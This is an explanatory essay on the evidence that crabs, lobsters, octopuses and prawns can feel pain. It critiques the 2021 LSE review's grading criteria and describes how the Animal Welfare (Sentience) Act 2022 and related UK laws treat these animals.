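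Her questions can also have different answers in practice. A rationed breeder hen is healthier than a fully fed one but doesn't have what she wants. To decide how much to feed her, someone has to compare hunger with disease. The feeling-based account at least provides a basis for the comparison, which is how bad each is for the hen to experience, though nobody yet has a good way to measure that.

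## Crabs and lobsters in British law

British law has long protected chickens from cruelty, but not crabs. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against cruelty in England and Wales, covers all vertebrates except humans, but no invertebrates. Ministers can extend it to other animals only if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals are "capable of experiencing pain or suffering". To use this power, they have to decide how much evidence is enough.

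In 2021 Defra, the government department responsible for animal welfare, commissioned a team at the London School of Economics (LSE) to review the evidence of sentience in two groups of invertebrates, cephalopods (such as octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (such as crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps). *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 studies. Jonathan Birch, who later analysed trade-offs with Brown, led the team.

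### Eight criteria

Birch and colleagues define sentience as the capacity to have feelings, such as pain, hunger, warmth, comfort and joy, whether or not the being can reflect on them. In 2018 the government's Animal Welfare Committee had used a narrower definition, the capacity to experience pain, distress or harm. By that definition, a bee that could enjoy sugar but could not suffer would not be sentient. Birch and colleagues would count this bee as sentient, but they concentrate on pain and distress because welfare law does.

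Their criteria revise a list that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics drew up in 1991. Under that list, an animal earned credit for responding to harm much as a human would, which would include pulling a hand off a hot stove, and for responses that persist after the harm. But responses can persist simply because harm has made an animal more sensitive, which happens even in jellyfish. The new behavioural criteria are meant to pick out abilities that need a brain to combine information.

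The table shows how far something that apparently feels nothing can get with each criterion.

| Criterion | What can meet it, or come close, apparently without feeling |
|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | A severed octopus arm pulls away from pinches and acid |
| 2. Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Much of what such regions do in people is unfelt |
| 3. Nerve connections between the two | The same applies |
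| 4. Drugs or the body's own chemicals change responses to harm | Morphine weakens tail withdrawal in rats with a severed spinal cord |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Hungry nematodes cross a dangerous barrier to reach a food smell |
| 6. Tending or guarding the injured spot | Headless frogs wipe acid off their skin |
| 7. Learning to associate things with harm, or new ways to avoid it | Severed spinal cords learn that one stimulus predicts another |
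| 8. Seeking or valuing a painkiller when injured | No clear example |

Birch and colleagues are aware of most of these problems. They say that no single criterion is conclusive and that an animal without feelings could easily have nociceptors. They also don't count a trade-off in which one stimulus merely suppresses a reflex, which excludes the worm.

Birch and colleagues deal less successfully with learning. In 1981 Dunn and Barnes reported that shore crabs could learn to hold up a leg to avoid shocks even after losing the connection to their brains. Birch and colleagues write that this result, if reliable, would cast doubt on criterion 7. They reject it because Dunn and Barnes left out 40% of their data and got four positive results from 20 significance tests. Those are good reasons to disregard the study, but Grau's rats learned much the same thing under far better controls.

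Birch and colleagues count all associative learning towards the criterion, although they accept that people can learn simple associations unconsciously. They think other kinds of learning, such as learning across a gap in time, are stronger evidence of sentience.

### How the criteria become a grade

Birch and colleagues rate their confidence that each group of animals meets each criterion. "Very high" confidence means there is no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" means they are convinced although some doubt remains. "Low" means there is little good evidence either way, not that the animals probably fail the criterion.

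They then count the criteria that a group meets with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight amount to "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six to "strong", three or four to "substantial", and two to "some". With one or none, sentience is "unknown or unlikely".

| Animals | Criteria met | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | Strong |
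| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 1, 2, 6 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | Substantial |
| Caridean shrimps | 1, 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps, including king prawns | 1 | Unknown or unlikely |

Birch and colleagues conclude that the evidence of sentience in caridean shrimps is substantial, but by their own count it qualifies only as "some" evidence. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (2022), a journal version of the review, gives crabs and lobsters the same grades as the original.

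The rating for octopuses would drop to "strong" without one experiment, which Robyn Crook published in 2021. She injected acetic acid into one arm of each of eight octopuses and confined them in the chamber they had liked best. They later avoided it. When she numbed the injected arm with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, in another chamber, octopuses came to prefer that chamber. Octopuses injected with salt water instead of acid did not change their preferences. Hens with broken keels passed the same kind of test, and the result is much harder to explain as a reflex than wiping or withdrawal.

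The best evidence of sentience in true crabs comes from experiments on injury and learning. After researchers injected formalin into one claw, crabs rubbed it with the other, and while walking they put the uninjured claw on the ground about four times as often. In another experiment, crabs that received shocks in a lit chamber were each paired with a crab that received the same shocks in the dark. A day later, the crabs shocked in the light took longer to enter the lit chamber.

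The evidence from drugs is weaker than the crabs' "very high" rating suggests. Morphine made one species less likely to defend itself against shocks, but it left shore crabs limp. Birch and colleagues concede that the morphine results fit a general loss of responsiveness as well as they fit pain relief. The criterion is easy to meet because it requires only effects "consistent with" less pain. A stricter reader who rated this evidence medium would have to lower the crabs' overall grade from "strong" to "substantial".

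Hermit crabs got only a medium rating for trade-offs, partly because the results of the shell experiments were barely significant. One had a p-value of 0.0465, which would have been 0.093 with the more usual two-tailed test.

Counting criteria also treats them as equally informative. Birch and colleagues say that seeking a painkiller is compelling evidence and that having nociceptors is not, but each adds one to the total. They avoided numerical weights because these would be partly arbitrary, but equal weights are arbitrary too. Equal weighting lets lobsters reach the "substantial" grade without high confidence that they tend wounds, make trade-offs, learn about harm or seek relief.

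A grade isn't a probability, either. Suppose animals that feel are 1.5 times as likely to meet each of five criteria as animals that don't. If the five criteria are independent, meeting them all should raise an observer's confidence that an animal feels from 20% to about 65%. If one unfelt mechanism produces all five, they count as one piece of evidence, and confidence should rise only to about 27%. In the review's foreword, the psychologist Nicola Clayton says it would be interesting to know which criteria tend to go together, and nobody has worked this out.

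### Why the review included prawns

Birch and colleagues recommended that welfare law cover all cephalopods and decapods. They argued that the grades largely reflect which animals scientists have studied. Much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats, yet the law doesn't exclude mammals that nobody has tested. They also thought that a law covering crabs but not lobsters would confuse people.

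This is persuasive for lobsters but less so for penaeid shrimps, because the team had low confidence even that these animals' brains combine information from different senses. The comparison with rats is also limited, because all mammals share the layered cortex that seems to matter for feeling in people, whereas nobody knows which part of a crab's nervous system a prawn would have to share for evidence about crabs to apply to it.

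### Painkillers for Norway lobsters

Newer evidence comes from Norway lobsters, also known as langoustines or scampi. Kasiouras, Rotllant and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus*, studied 105 males in seven groups. Three groups received a ten-second electric shock in water, one after an hour with lidocaine in its tank, one after an injection of aspirin, and one without any drug. Three matching groups went through the same handling without a shock, and the researchers left the last group undisturbed.

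A frightened lobster escapes by flipping its tail. The researchers analysed the behaviour of 13 lobsters in each group.

| Treatment | Lobsters that flipped their tails |
|---|---|
| Shock alone | 13 of 13 |
| Shock after lidocaine | 7 of 13 |
| Shock after aspirin | 3 of 13 |
| No shock | None |

Undrugged lobsters typically flipped their tails about ten times during the shock. The drugged lobsters were about as active in their home tanks as the undrugged ones, so the drugs had not simply made them sluggish.

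The aspirin result is hard to interpret. The researchers dissolved the aspirin in alcohol, and no group was injected with alcohol alone. Lobsters that had the injection also groomed more before the experiment and had more lactate in their blood, which can be a sign of stress. The alcohol or the needle might explain some of the effect.

The lidocaine result is clearer, but lidocaine numbs nerves and would weaken a reflex as well as pain. Kasiouras and colleagues argue that the drugs would have had no effect if the shock had acted directly on the nerves that move the tail. That argument is doubtful for lidocaine, which can block those nerves too. The study also found no lasting effect of the shock. Afterwards, shocked lobsters were no more active than lobsters that had only been moved to the shock tank and back.

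Kasiouras and colleagues present their results mainly as evidence of nociception, which seems right. The results wouldn't change the lobsters' grade, since lobsters and crayfish already met the criterion about drugs. Crook's test would tell us more, but in 2021 Birch and colleagues found no evidence either way on whether any decapod values pain relief.

### What the 2022 Act requires

The government accepted the main recommendation. On 19 November 2021, it extended a bill already before Parliament to cover decapods and cephalopods, as LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reported. The bill became law the following April as the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*.

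The Act requires the government to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee. The committee may examine any policy of the UK government, except on matters devolved to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. It reports on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to ways the policy might harm the welfare of animals "as sentient beings". Ministers must respond to Parliament within three months, not counting its long breaks.

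Ministers don't have to follow the committee's advice, and the committee doesn't have to examine every policy. The Act doesn't make it an offence to boil a lobster alive, and it places no duties on fishers, shops or cooks. *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* (Jowitt, 2022) describes the law as potentially far-reaching but its actual impact as uncertain.

The Act partly replaces European law. Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU and its member states to pay full regard to animals' welfare because animals are sentient. EU law on animal sentience applied to Britain from 1997 until the start of 2021, according to The Vegan Society (2022). Both the Act and Article 13 make allowance for religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage.

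The Act covers all vertebrates except humans, all cephalopods and all decapods, but it doesn't define sentience. The official *Commentary on provisions of Act* explains that listing these animals recognises them as sentient. British law therefore recognises king prawns as sentient but not honeybees, although the evidence for bees is better. Ministers can add invertebrates to the list if both Houses of Parliament agree, but the Act gives them no similar power to remove any.

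### Live boiling

Killing a lobster in England falls under separate regulations from 2015. These already forbid causing invertebrates avoidable pain when killing them, but they don't define what that means for a lobster.

Birch and colleagues found that a large crab or lobster may take more than two minutes to die in boiling water. In one experiment, intense activity in the nervous system continued for 30 to 150 seconds, and smaller animals died sooner. That doesn't prove the animals felt anything for that long, but if they did, it could have been extremely painful. Some methods that seem gentler may be worse. A home freezer takes over an hour to kill a crab, and drowning one in fresh water can take all night.

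The team preferred electrical stunning or quick destruction of the nerve centres. A crab has two main nerve centres, so a trained person can kill it with two spikes. A lobster has 13 in a chain, so cutting only through the head leaves most of them intact. Electrical stunning is also uncertain, because it can cause a seizure-like state and reduce the nervous system's response to boiling water but doesn't eliminate it.

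Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England*, published in December 2025, promised guidance on which ways of killing decapods are compatible with the existing rules, including clarification that "live boiling is not an acceptable killing method". This states how the government interprets the 2015 regulations and does not create a new offence. In January 2026 there was still no guidance on killing decapods humanely, and there is no clear sign that Defra has issued it since.

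Other countries have gone further. Kasiouras and colleagues list Switzerland, Norway, Austria, New Zealand and some Australian territories as places that ban boiling lobsters alive, and Birch and colleagues add parts of Italy.

### Sentient in one law and not in another

On 8 January 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee, which the Act created, published *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*, an opinion on how British laws define "animal". The table shows how some of those laws treat three of the animals discussed so far.

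| Law | Trout | Octopuses | Crabs and lobsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Yes | No | No |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Killing regulations 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 | No | No | No |

A scientist in Britain needs a licence to carry out a painful experiment on an octopus but not on a lobster. People without veterinary training can legally perform procedures on fish that would count as surgery on a dog. The Animal Sentience Committee said these differences had no scientific justification and recommended that the main welfare laws adopt the 2022 Act's list. It also asked for a clear process for reviewing new evidence, such as evidence about insects.

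In March, the committee repeated its suggestion about the Animal Welfare Act in its response to Defra, *Animal welfare strategy for England 2025* (2026). It also questioned whether "unnecessary suffering", the idea that much cruelty law depends on, is fit for purpose.

On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals wrote to ministers in support of both recommendations. *Open Letter to the UK Government* (Veit, 2026) reproduces the letter, which Veit signed. The signatories point out that ministers have the power to add animals to the 2022 Act but no standing process for deciding when to do so. In his commentary, Veit adds that this gap matters most for insects, including those farmed for food and animal feed.

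### Acting on a realistic possibility

Birch and colleagues say that protecting these animals shouldn't depend on proof that they feel, because certainty is too much to demand when an animal may be suffering badly. Britain had already accepted this in 1993, when it brought the common octopus under the law on animal experiments. The chairman of the government's advisory committee said at the time that the evidence couldn't establish with any certainty that cephalopods feel pain, but he wanted to give the octopus the benefit of the doubt.

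The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), which nearly 600 academics have signed, takes a similar approach. The letter to ministers quotes it as saying that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of sentience in insects, and that ignoring this possibility when making relevant decisions is "irresponsible". The declaration is about conscious experience, or sentience in the wide sense, so the letter goes slightly further than the declaration's text. The difference is probably small in practice if, as Chalmers expects, nearly every conscious animal can feel good or bad.

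Precautionary reasoning also requires a response in proportion to the risk. One simple way to work this out is to take a precaution when

P(the animal feels) × harm prevented if it does > cost

Doubt about whether boiling hurts a lobster reduces what we should spend to spare it, but not to nothing. Suppose a restaurant would pay £1 to spare a lobster from boiling if it were certain that boiling hurt. At a probability of 20%, it should be willing to pay 20p, and at 1%, a penny. Someone who thinks ignoring real suffering is worse than wasting money might pay more.

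Critics object that this reasoning has no clear stopping point. Bees show several of the same markers as crabs, and even a nematode can weigh danger against food. Birch and colleagues can reply that jellyfish and sea anemones don't convincingly meet any of their eight criteria. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch adds that we need enough evidence about an animal to identify what might harm it and to design precautions. Animals for which we lack that evidence may call for research before regulation.

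This provides a stopping point, but it is vague, because nobody has said how probable a "realistic" possibility has to be, and it will move as research continues. Multiplying the probability of sentience by the number of animals doesn't set a limit, because even a tiny probability multiplied by a trillion farmed insects can be a large number.

Another worry is the burden on fisheries. Diggles and colleagues, who are sceptical about sentience in aquatic invertebrates as well as fish, want better evidence before governments legislate. Some of the burden would be real, because stunning equipment doesn't yet work well for small animals or at sea, and customers often want a whole lobster rather than one split lengthwise.

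But the 2022 Act doesn't impose these costs, and even the Animal Welfare Act exempts anything that happens in the normal course of fishing. Some of Birch and colleagues' proposals would also cost little. They would ban removing a crab's claws and throwing it back, which was illegal in Britain from 1986 to 2000, and stop online shops from sending live lobsters to untrained customers. They would ban boiling without stunning only where a more humane slaughter method is available.

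The objection that weak evidence decides the law is harder to answer. Birch and colleagues never had high confidence that any group failed a criterion, which they say is because Defra chose animals that already seemed likely to be sentient. But if reviewers treat missing results as gaps in research and count positive results towards a grade, more research will tend to raise grades. Clear negative results could lower grades if scientists publish them and reviewers give them enough weight.

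Defenders reply that weak evidence can justify a minor precaution without justifying a burdensome one. This is a good reply when the precaution is proportionate to the evidence. The list in the 2022 Act isn't proportionate, because an animal is either on it or not, so octopuses and king prawns have the same status. Later rules would have to match the precautions to the evidence, and most of those rules don't exist yet.

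### How much a lobster's pain counts

A minister who was certain that lobsters feel pain still wouldn't know how much that pain matters compared with a chicken's or a person's. The grades don't help, because they measure the strength of the evidence rather than the intensity of the feelings. Octopuses have a better grade than crabs, but a crab might still suffer more in boiling water than an octopus would. Singer's principle that similar suffering counts equally doesn't settle the question either, because we don't know whether the suffering is similar.

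Some researchers try to estimate an animal's "welfare range", the distance between the best and worst it can feel at one time, compared with a human's. The best-known attempt is by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. It listed dozens of traits that might indicate a wider range, such as kinds of learning and emotional behaviour, and checked which species have them. It combined several methods of turning the traits into a number and allowed for the chance that the animal feels nothing. Its central estimates in 2023 were about a third of a human's range for a chicken and about 2% for a crab, with plausible values for the crab from zero to about 40%.

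The result depends heavily on the method. Some people would scale the range by the number of nerve cells, of which a human brain has about 86 billion and a lobster roughly 100,000. The table gives the result under three assumptions for a lobster that spends two and a half minutes in the worst pain it can feel.

| Assumed welfare range | Equivalent time in the worst human pain |
|---|---|
| The same as a human's | 150 seconds |
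| 2% of a human's | 3 seconds |
| In proportion to nerve cells | Less than a thousandth of a second |

A larger brain might produce stronger feelings, or it might use its extra cells for other things, such as language and planning. Simple animals might even need stronger pain, because they can't reason about danger and have to learn from pain alone.

An animal's behaviour shows how its feelings compare with each other, but not how intense they are. If every pleasure and pain a lobster had were a tenth as strong, a shock would still be worse than bright light and a good shelter would still be worth some discomfort, so the lobster would make the same choices. Counting the traits it shares with us doesn't show intensity either, since nobody has established that animals with more of these traits feel things more intensely.

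Some decisions don't require an estimate of how intense an animal's pain is. Stunning a lobster is better than boiling it alive whether its pain is faint or terrible, as long as stunning works and costs little. But Defra also has to divide money and enforcement between lobsters and broiler chickens with painful legs, which requires at least a rough idea of how their suffering compares.
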